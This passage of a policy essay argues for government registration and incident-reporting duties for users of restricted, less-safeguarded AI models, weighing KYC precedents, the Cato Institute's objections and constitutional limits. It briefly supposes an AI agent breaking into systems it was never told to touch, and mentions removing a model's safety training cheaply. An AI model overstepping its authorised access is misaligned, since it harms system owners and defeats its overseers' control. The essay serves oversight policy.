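Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. Some safeguards remain even in Daybreak Red, and OpenAI can block a request that looks malicious.

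The company cannot easily check that a customer has permission to test a system. If a security firm says a hospital has hired it to look for weaknesses, the request may look the same whether or not the contract exists. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about who was using its models, which systems those users were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

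OpenAI can learn something from what customers ask its models to do, but some customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which limits what the company keeps. Daybreak approval doesn't include this arrangement. A customer that has Zero Data Retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some safety checks can continue. This condition is sensible because a customer's initial statement of its plans is much less useful if nobody can later compare it with what the customer did.

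Individuals can lose access if they stop meeting the security requirements. Someone who removes their only security key has to prove their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to verify again. The company could correct its mistake because it controlled the accounts, but a government can't remotely disable a plague sample that it wrongly allowed someone to have.

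These continuing conditions mostly concern the account. OpenAI's published requirements do not include regular reports on which systems a customer tested, what it found or how many employees used the model. A customer's contract could require more, but the information would still go to OpenAI.

### When the government approves the customers

The US government became more directly involved in 2026. In June, it issued an export directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later gave permission covering more than 100 US organisations. Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also involved approvals for individual customers.

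Officials have to know who a customer is before approving it, but the AI company can tell them. The approval doesn't by itself require the customer to report anything, either at the start or later. It is closer to the authorisation for a single transfer of a plague sample than to the registration that applies to a laboratory for as long as it holds the sample.

A list of approved customers can also go out of date. OpenAI now lets people without Daybreak approval use GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of that model, with its standard safeguards. Officials would learn very little about who uses it today from the names they approved earlier in the year.

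### Security for everyone with privileged access

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes a legal duty that would continue after approval. Outsiders would have to match their security to the danger of their access. This would apply to evaluators and also to ordinary customers with privileged access that someone could misuse. For example, a bank that used a model with fewer safeguards to test its own network would have to protect that access as carefully as a professional evaluator with the same version.

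This is similar to the select agent rules, which require each laboratory's security to match the risk of what it holds. But a plague laboratory must give the government its security plan when it registers and at each renewal, while Anthropic's proposal does not require customers to send anyone a plan. The developer would have to document its own security, including how it controls trusted partners' access, if the government asked. Officials could therefore learn about customers' security only indirectly.

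The framework would require developers to tell the government if someone stole a model's weights. But if someone stole a customer's login and used the model through it, the developer would generally not have to report this unless it led to serious harm.

### Who hears when something goes wrong?

The differences between the two systems are greatest after the user has gained access:

| Event | Laboratory with plague | Daybreak Red customer |
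|---|---|---|
| A new employee needs access | The FBI checks the person and the government decides | The customer's administrator decides |
| The planned work changes | The government must approve the change first | The customer must stay within the use that OpenAI approved |
| An employee loses access | The laboratory tells the government immediately, with the reason | The customer changes its own settings |
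| Officials want to check | They can inspect without warning | No equivalent inspection |
| A sample or login goes missing | The laboratory tells the government and law enforcement immediately | No equivalent report to a government |

Other laws may still require the customer to report some incidents, such as a theft of personal data, whether or not the thief used an AI model. But the report might not mention the model, and it could go to an agency that isn't concerned with who has access to one.

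The state AI laws would generally not require OpenAI to report that a thief had used a customer's Daybreak Red account over a weekend before being locked out, unless the thief's use of the model had killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. By contrast, a laboratory that discovered a vial of plague was missing would have to call the government that day, and its written report would be due the following week even if the vial had turned up by then.

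## Should users of the most capable models report to a government?

Lawmakers could make users of restricted models register with a government agency and report certain incidents. The case for this is good when a provider has relaxed a model's safeguards for a particular user. It is much weaker for people who use the ordinary versions, because their reports would expose a lot of their private lives while revealing very little about crime.

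### What would users report?

Suppose an agency draws a capability line around versions of models that could materially help with a serious cyber or biological attack and that providers don't offer to the general public. Before a provider switched on such a version, the user would file a short form with:

- its legal name and address, and the name of anyone who owns at least 25% of it
- a person responsible for the access, and a security contact whom officials can reach at any hour
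- the providers and model versions it will use
- its general purpose, such as "testing our own network"

The form would leave out the user's prompts, clients and findings. The user would update the form within 30 days of a change, confirm it once a year and close it when access ends.

The user would also have to report the theft of its login details within 24 hours. It would have 72 hours to report serious misuse by its staff or a loss of control, such as an AI agent breaking into a system that the user never told it to touch. The state AI laws generally don't require developers to report such a break-in.

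The agency would give each user a number. Providers would check that it was valid and attach it to the user's accounts to match them to filings, much as brokers do for large traders. A broker may keep trading for a large trader that hasn't registered, but an AI provider could be stricter, because it can move an unregistered customer to the ordinary version of a model without ending the customer's access altogether. Officials could not reject a user who had completed the form, so this would still be a reporting duty and not a licence.

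For example, a security firm with 12 employees might use restricted models from two companies. If a thief takes over its account with one of them, the firm reports the theft to the agency. The agency knows about the other account from the form, so it warns the other company the same day. The firm could give that warning itself, but a small business in the middle of an attack may not think of it.

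A Senate bill from September 2026, which has not become law, would create similar reporting duties for military suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI systems, or for services that use them. The company must also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A business that only used another company's model could therefore have to report thefts and sabotage, within 72 hours for anything that posed an acute risk to national security, and recertify its security information at least every 90 days.

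### What do providers already know?

Providers have some of the records that matching would require. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that four large platforms link requests to customers' accounts, though this falls short of a full know-your-customer (KYC) check. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models in uses that could be helpful or harmful.

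A provider may know little about the person behind an account. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens only, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

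If a government required every user of a popular model to register, providers would have to collect registration information from a huge number of people. Limiting the requirement to users of restricted versions would create far less new work, because providers already vet those customers.

### Spending, agents or safeguards?

A legislature could instead set the threshold by how much a customer spends or how many AI agents it runs. Companies already use volume to decide which customers to check. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for KYC checks on "users with high output needs".

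These four invented users show how the triggers differ. The spending test covers anyone who spends more than $1 million a year, the agent test covers anyone who runs more than 1,000 agents at once, and the safeguards test covers anyone with a restricted version.

| User | Yearly spending | Agents at once | Version | Tests that make it report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer | $40 million | 20,000 | Ordinary | Spending and agents |
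| Drug company | $5 million | 400 | Ordinary | Spending |
| Security firm | $60,000 | 30 | Restricted | Safeguards |
| Lone criminal | $400 | 2 | Ordinary | None |

Volume of use is a poor proxy for misuse, because honest businesses repeat the same task many times, while an attacker may need only one working method. A retailer whose agents answer millions of questions about late parcels may spend far more than a security firm, but someone who stole the security firm's account could do much more damage. A customer can also hide its volume by splitting its use across several accounts.

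Counting agents is also hard because nobody has settled what counts as one. A single agent that works for 100 hours may do as much as 100 agents that each work for an hour, and some agents start others to help them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal answer, in which agents that take economically significant actions would belong to a registered entity, called an A-corp, and would show its credentials when they did business. With such a registry, officials could at least tell which agents belonged to the same A-corp.

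Volume is more useful for predicting accidents. A company with 20,000 agents has more chances for one to go wrong, and a fault they all share could do damage in many places at once. It would make sense to require loss-of-control reports from very large users even if they had only ordinary versions. But the number of agents matters less than what they can do without a person's approval. An agent that needs approval for every purchase is safer than one that can rent its own computers.

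Access to a version with fewer safeguards is the best trigger for reports about misuse. It is also easy to apply, because the provider has to change a setting before the customer gets access. But the provider decides which versions count as restricted, and it could relax the safeguards for everyone to spare its customers the paperwork. The agency would therefore need the power to add a version to the list of restricted versions itself.

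None of the triggers covers a lone criminal with an ordinary account. A government could find that person only by registering every user or relying on providers to notice suspicious requests.

### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Most proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI concern companies that rent out computers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that cloud companies should verify any customer that uses enough computing power to train a frontier model. They would identify the customer's directors and owners, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

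Cloud companies could apply this threshold without looking at a customer's data, because they bill for how long each chip is in use. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 400 trillion operations per second, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Checking what the customer uses the chips for is harder. Training a model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing, so a customer could lie about which it is doing. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how the customer connects the chips, which tends to differ between training and running a model.

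The scheme covers the development of models but not people who use finished ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that governments could require incident reports from a risky subset of businesses that modify someone else's model, but it also excludes anyone who uses a model without modifying it.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US providers to verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that providers would have collected payment details and the internet addresses from which customers logged in, and kept records of their checks for two years. They would also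 have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any reseller that did not correct its failings within 30 days.

Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to take effect later that year, but it did not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The part about training AI models relied on the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The identity checks came from a separate 2021 order.

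In November 2026, BIS introduced customer checks through its chip licensing rules. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't say who owns those customers, the supplier must resolve the problem before providing the chips.

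The threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore reaches customers much smaller than a frontier developer. But it sorts them by nationality and does nothing about an American who misuses a model.

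BIS may also face a challenge to its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also asked Congress for new legislation. The House passed that legislation, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule.

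Only one of these recent proposals deals directly with the users of finished models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously. As capability increased, users of the middle tier would have to identify themselves. Only approved organisations could use the most capable systems, and providers would record all of that use. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated.

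This is a sensible way to sort models, but recording everything goes much further than requiring a short form. The paper also leaves the exact boundaries to regulators. One high score is enough to put a system in the top tier, so a cautious regulator could place most useful agents there.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a lighter approach, in which exporters check their customers and then submit a standard form confirming that they verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. An AI provider could similarly certify twice a year that every restricted account had a valid number. The agency would need the provider's customer files only if it had a reason to doubt the certificate.

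### The Cato Institute's objections

In November 2026, the Cato Institute listed eight premises behind KYC rules and argued that they do not hold for AI. It considered a hypothetical law that would require AI companies to monitor customers who do cybersecurity work and ask them how many accounts they want, what share of those accounts will be used for it, and what the tasks are. The short form would require much less, so some of the objections apply to it only weakly.

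Cato does not dispute that Americans are generally free to trade without telling the government. It treats a reporting duty as an exception that needs justification, which is a reasonable starting point.

A government must then be able to separate risky transactions from the rest. Cato doubts that it can, because routine software repairs and research into new weaknesses are both "cyber-related", and companies might avoid useful security work to escape the rules. This is a good argument against basing the duty on what the customer does. Basing it on access to a restricted version avoids the problem, since a company either has that access or does not.

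Cato also wants governments to try alternatives first, such as heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger cyber defences. All of these would help, and stronger defences would work even against attackers who never register. But heavier penalties do little to deter attackers whom nobody can identify or whom US courts can't reach. A legislature could meet part of Cato's objection by making the duty expire after three years unless the agency showed that the reports had been useful.

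Cato next disputes the premise that more information about customers leads to better enforcement. It cites the bank-reporting system but overstates the imbalance between that system's costs and results. Its stronger evidence is Congress's attempts to reduce the paperwork. In 1994, Congress told the Treasury to cut cash reports by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that their volume was once again interfering with law enforcement. AI companies that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would probably flag every doubtful case, as banks do. The registration form avoids this problem because it requires no judgment about who is suspicious. The incident reports do require judgment, so the law should define them narrowly and penalize only deliberate concealment.

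Even with good information, a provider may not be able to tell a criminal from an honest customer. Cato gives the example of a security tester working for a rural hospital and a ransomware gang member who type the same request. If the provider asks about their plans, the tester will tell the truth and the criminal will lie, so the system "will filter for candor, more so than criminality". A form still gives the provider something to check, such as whether the hospital hired the tester, and gives investigators someone to contact after an attack.

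Cato also worries that the government would collect unnecessary information. Descriptions of a security firm's work could expose its clients' unfixed weaknesses, and researchers or journalists might stop asking about attacks if they thought officials could read their questions. BlueDot Impact, which explains AI safety ideas to the public, adds that people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, so linking those conversations to a verified identity could do them serious harm. These objections are decisive against sending the government everyone's requests, but they have less force against a form with an entry like "Birchwood Security, testing our own network".

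Cato then questions whether detection would lead to enforcement, since US investigators can do little about a foreign criminal. But a provider can close a foreign account within minutes, without a trial or extradition. The attacker may move elsewhere, but closing the account can still interrupt an attack.

The last premise is that enforcement serves the public. Cato predicts that agencies would pursue start-ups because they are easier targets, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition. A short form that is free to file would limit this effect, but officials could also abuse a list of who uses the strongest models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told the government which partners had early access to GPT-5.6. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party's national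 committee early access and deny it to the other's. Officials who can't reject a filing have less opportunity to do this. The law should also forbid them to use the list for any purpose except security.

Despite its objections, Cato considers KYC checks a sensible precaution when a laboratory gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. The short form would cover a similar group, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the government should also have their names.

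### How many flags would be right?

Cato's worry about useless reports is partly about arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 50,000 users, 10 of whom misuse the model, and that its detection system catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The system flags eight of the ten misusers. It also flags 1% of the 49,990 honest users, or about 500 people. Only eight of the about 508 flags, or 1.6%, are correct.

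Now suppose that the provider examines only a tier of 2,000 users with restricted access, and that eight of the ten misusers are among them. On average, the same system flags 6.4 misusers and about 20 honest users, so about 24% of the flags are correct. An investigator who spends one working day on each flag could check them all in just over five weeks, compared with about two years for the flags from the whole population.

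The improvement depends on the misusers being in the tier:

| Group | Users | Misusers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50,000 | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Tier with most of the misusers | 2,000 | 8 | 6.4 | 20 | 24% |
| Tier with a few of them | 2,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Tier no riskier than average | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 1.6% |

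In the last row, the investigator has less work, but each flag is as likely to be wrong as before, and nearly all the misusers are outside the tier. A tier based on spending could easily turn out like this, or worse, if most big spenders are ordinary businesses.

Nobody knows which row best describes restricted access. People who want help with an attack have a good reason to seek a version with fewer safeguards, but the identity check will deter some of them, who may try to trick the ordinary version instead. A provider could estimate the answer by comparing confirmed cases of misuse inside and outside its restricted programme, and a legislature should ask for those figures before it sets the reporting threshold.

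More accurate flags would help as much as a smaller tier. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest users, about 14% of flags would be right even among all 50,000 users. The forms could help investigators quickly clear honest users whose flagged work matched what they had registered to do. If half of the 20 honest users flagged in the tier were cleared this way, the share of remaining flags that were right would rise from 24% to 39%, unless the misusers had given equally convincing purposes.

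### How would people avoid reporting?

Some users would split their work among several accounts, as bank customers do with cash. This would defeat a threshold based on spending or agents, but not one based on restricted access, since every restricted account would need a number. An attacker could still divide a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and give them to ordinary models from different companies, so that each company would see only a fragment. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to catch customers who split up their computing, but they warn that US competition law may restrict this. AI providers would probably also need legal guidance before sharing information about customers.

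Others would use a false or stolen identity. Some commenters on the plans for the cloud rule told BIS that it would be ineffective because skilled attackers know how to get around identity checks. That is probably true of the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence agencies. A registration system might also make an honest firm's account more valuable to steal. The duty to report stolen logins may therefore be more useful than the form, because it gives providers a chance to shut the thief out and doesn't depend on the thief's honesty.

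A user could also avoid reporting by going to a foreign provider. US chip rules had a similar gap. When the US stopped companies in China from buying its most advanced chips, many apparently rented the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already prohibited this, but it didn't issue a rule expressly prohibiting it until November 2026. A duty on AI users would have the same gap unless other countries with leading AI companies adopted something similar.

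Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to deal with because no provider can match accounts, notice a theft or withdraw access. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that developers should not release the weights of the most capable systems. That policy would be far more intrusive than a reporting duty and would give up benefits including private use and independent research.

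When an open-weight model matches a version on the agency's list, the agency should remove that version. Otherwise, honest companies would keep filing forms about a capability that criminals can get by downloading the open-weight model.

### What does the US Constitution allow?

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has accepted some compulsory reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it voted six to three to uphold a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions. Two justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, warned that significantly extending the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a lot about a person's activities and beliefs.

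A form that asks only for a company's name and type of access should be fairly safe under this decision, but a duty to hand over what people type into a model would be much riskier. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, even though the company holds the records. Judges could reason similarly about conversations with an AI model, which may reveal even more.

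*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how officials can inspect a provider's records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotel owners who refused could be arrested without a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first, but it left the duty to keep records in place. An AI law could similarly require providers to keep certain records, but officials should normally need a subpoena that the provider can challenge to inspect them.

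The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, where officials can sometimes inspect without this step. In *Patel*, it said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. Supporters of surprise inspections of AI users, similar to the inspections of laboratories that handle plague, would have to persuade judges that AI belonged in this category.

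Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be forced to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. This protects individuals but not companies, so it matters mainly for people who register as individuals. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler could refuse to register for a gambling tax because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. That law applied to drivers in general, most of whom had committed no crime.

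The registration form resembles the drivers' duty, because most people with restricted access use it lawfully. A rule that made individuals report their own misuse would resemble the gambling tax. Congress could exempt people from reporting their own crimes, or stop prosecutors from using the reports against them. It took the second approach for gun registration after the government lost a similar case in 1968, and the court upheld the revised law in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

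Free speech is the least predictable issue. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, since many would be afraid to ask. A law that made people register before they could ask an AI model about politics would have the same fault. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court let Texas require pornography websites to verify that visitors were adults. Courts can therefore uphold an identity check that serves an important purpose and does not burden speech too much.

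*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the closest warning for a registry of users. California required charities to give it the names of their largest donors, which it was supposed to keep confidential, to help it investigate fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them, and could have requested them during an investigation instead. The state had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A user registry would be easier to defend if it were small, investigators used it, and officials could show that they kept it secure.

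### What if someone steals the reports?

Cato warns that stored records of security work would become a "honeypot" listing the systems that companies were testing and the weaknesses they had found. Government databases are vulnerable too. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC system through which large traders file Form 13H, and stole companies' unpublished earnings announcements. Traders used them to make more than $4 million.

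In February 2025, the SEC let brokers stop sending individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail because it decided that holding them there wasn't worth the risk. Brokers still hold those details, and regulators can ask for them when they need to identify someone.

The same division would suit AI. The agency would know the names and numbers of registered users but not what they did with a model, while each provider would keep its own records of their requests. A thief who broke into the agency would learn which companies had access to restricted models. That could help the thief choose whom to attack next, but the agency would hold no passwords or lists of weaknesses. *How to Count AIs* suggests a similar arrangement for its agent registry, in which businesses would normally see only the registered entity's credentials, but investigators could find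 out who was behind it if they had to.

This slows the response to an emergency, because officials must ask the provider for its records, and the provider may no longer have them. If a firm discovered that its login had been stolen 40 days earlier, OpenAI's default 30-day logs would no longer cover the day of the theft. Keeping every customer's requests for five years, as banks must do with their records, would solve this problem but create a much larger target for hackers. A better rule would require providers to keep the logs of restricted accounts for a few months, and to preserve a user's records as soon as that user reports a theft.
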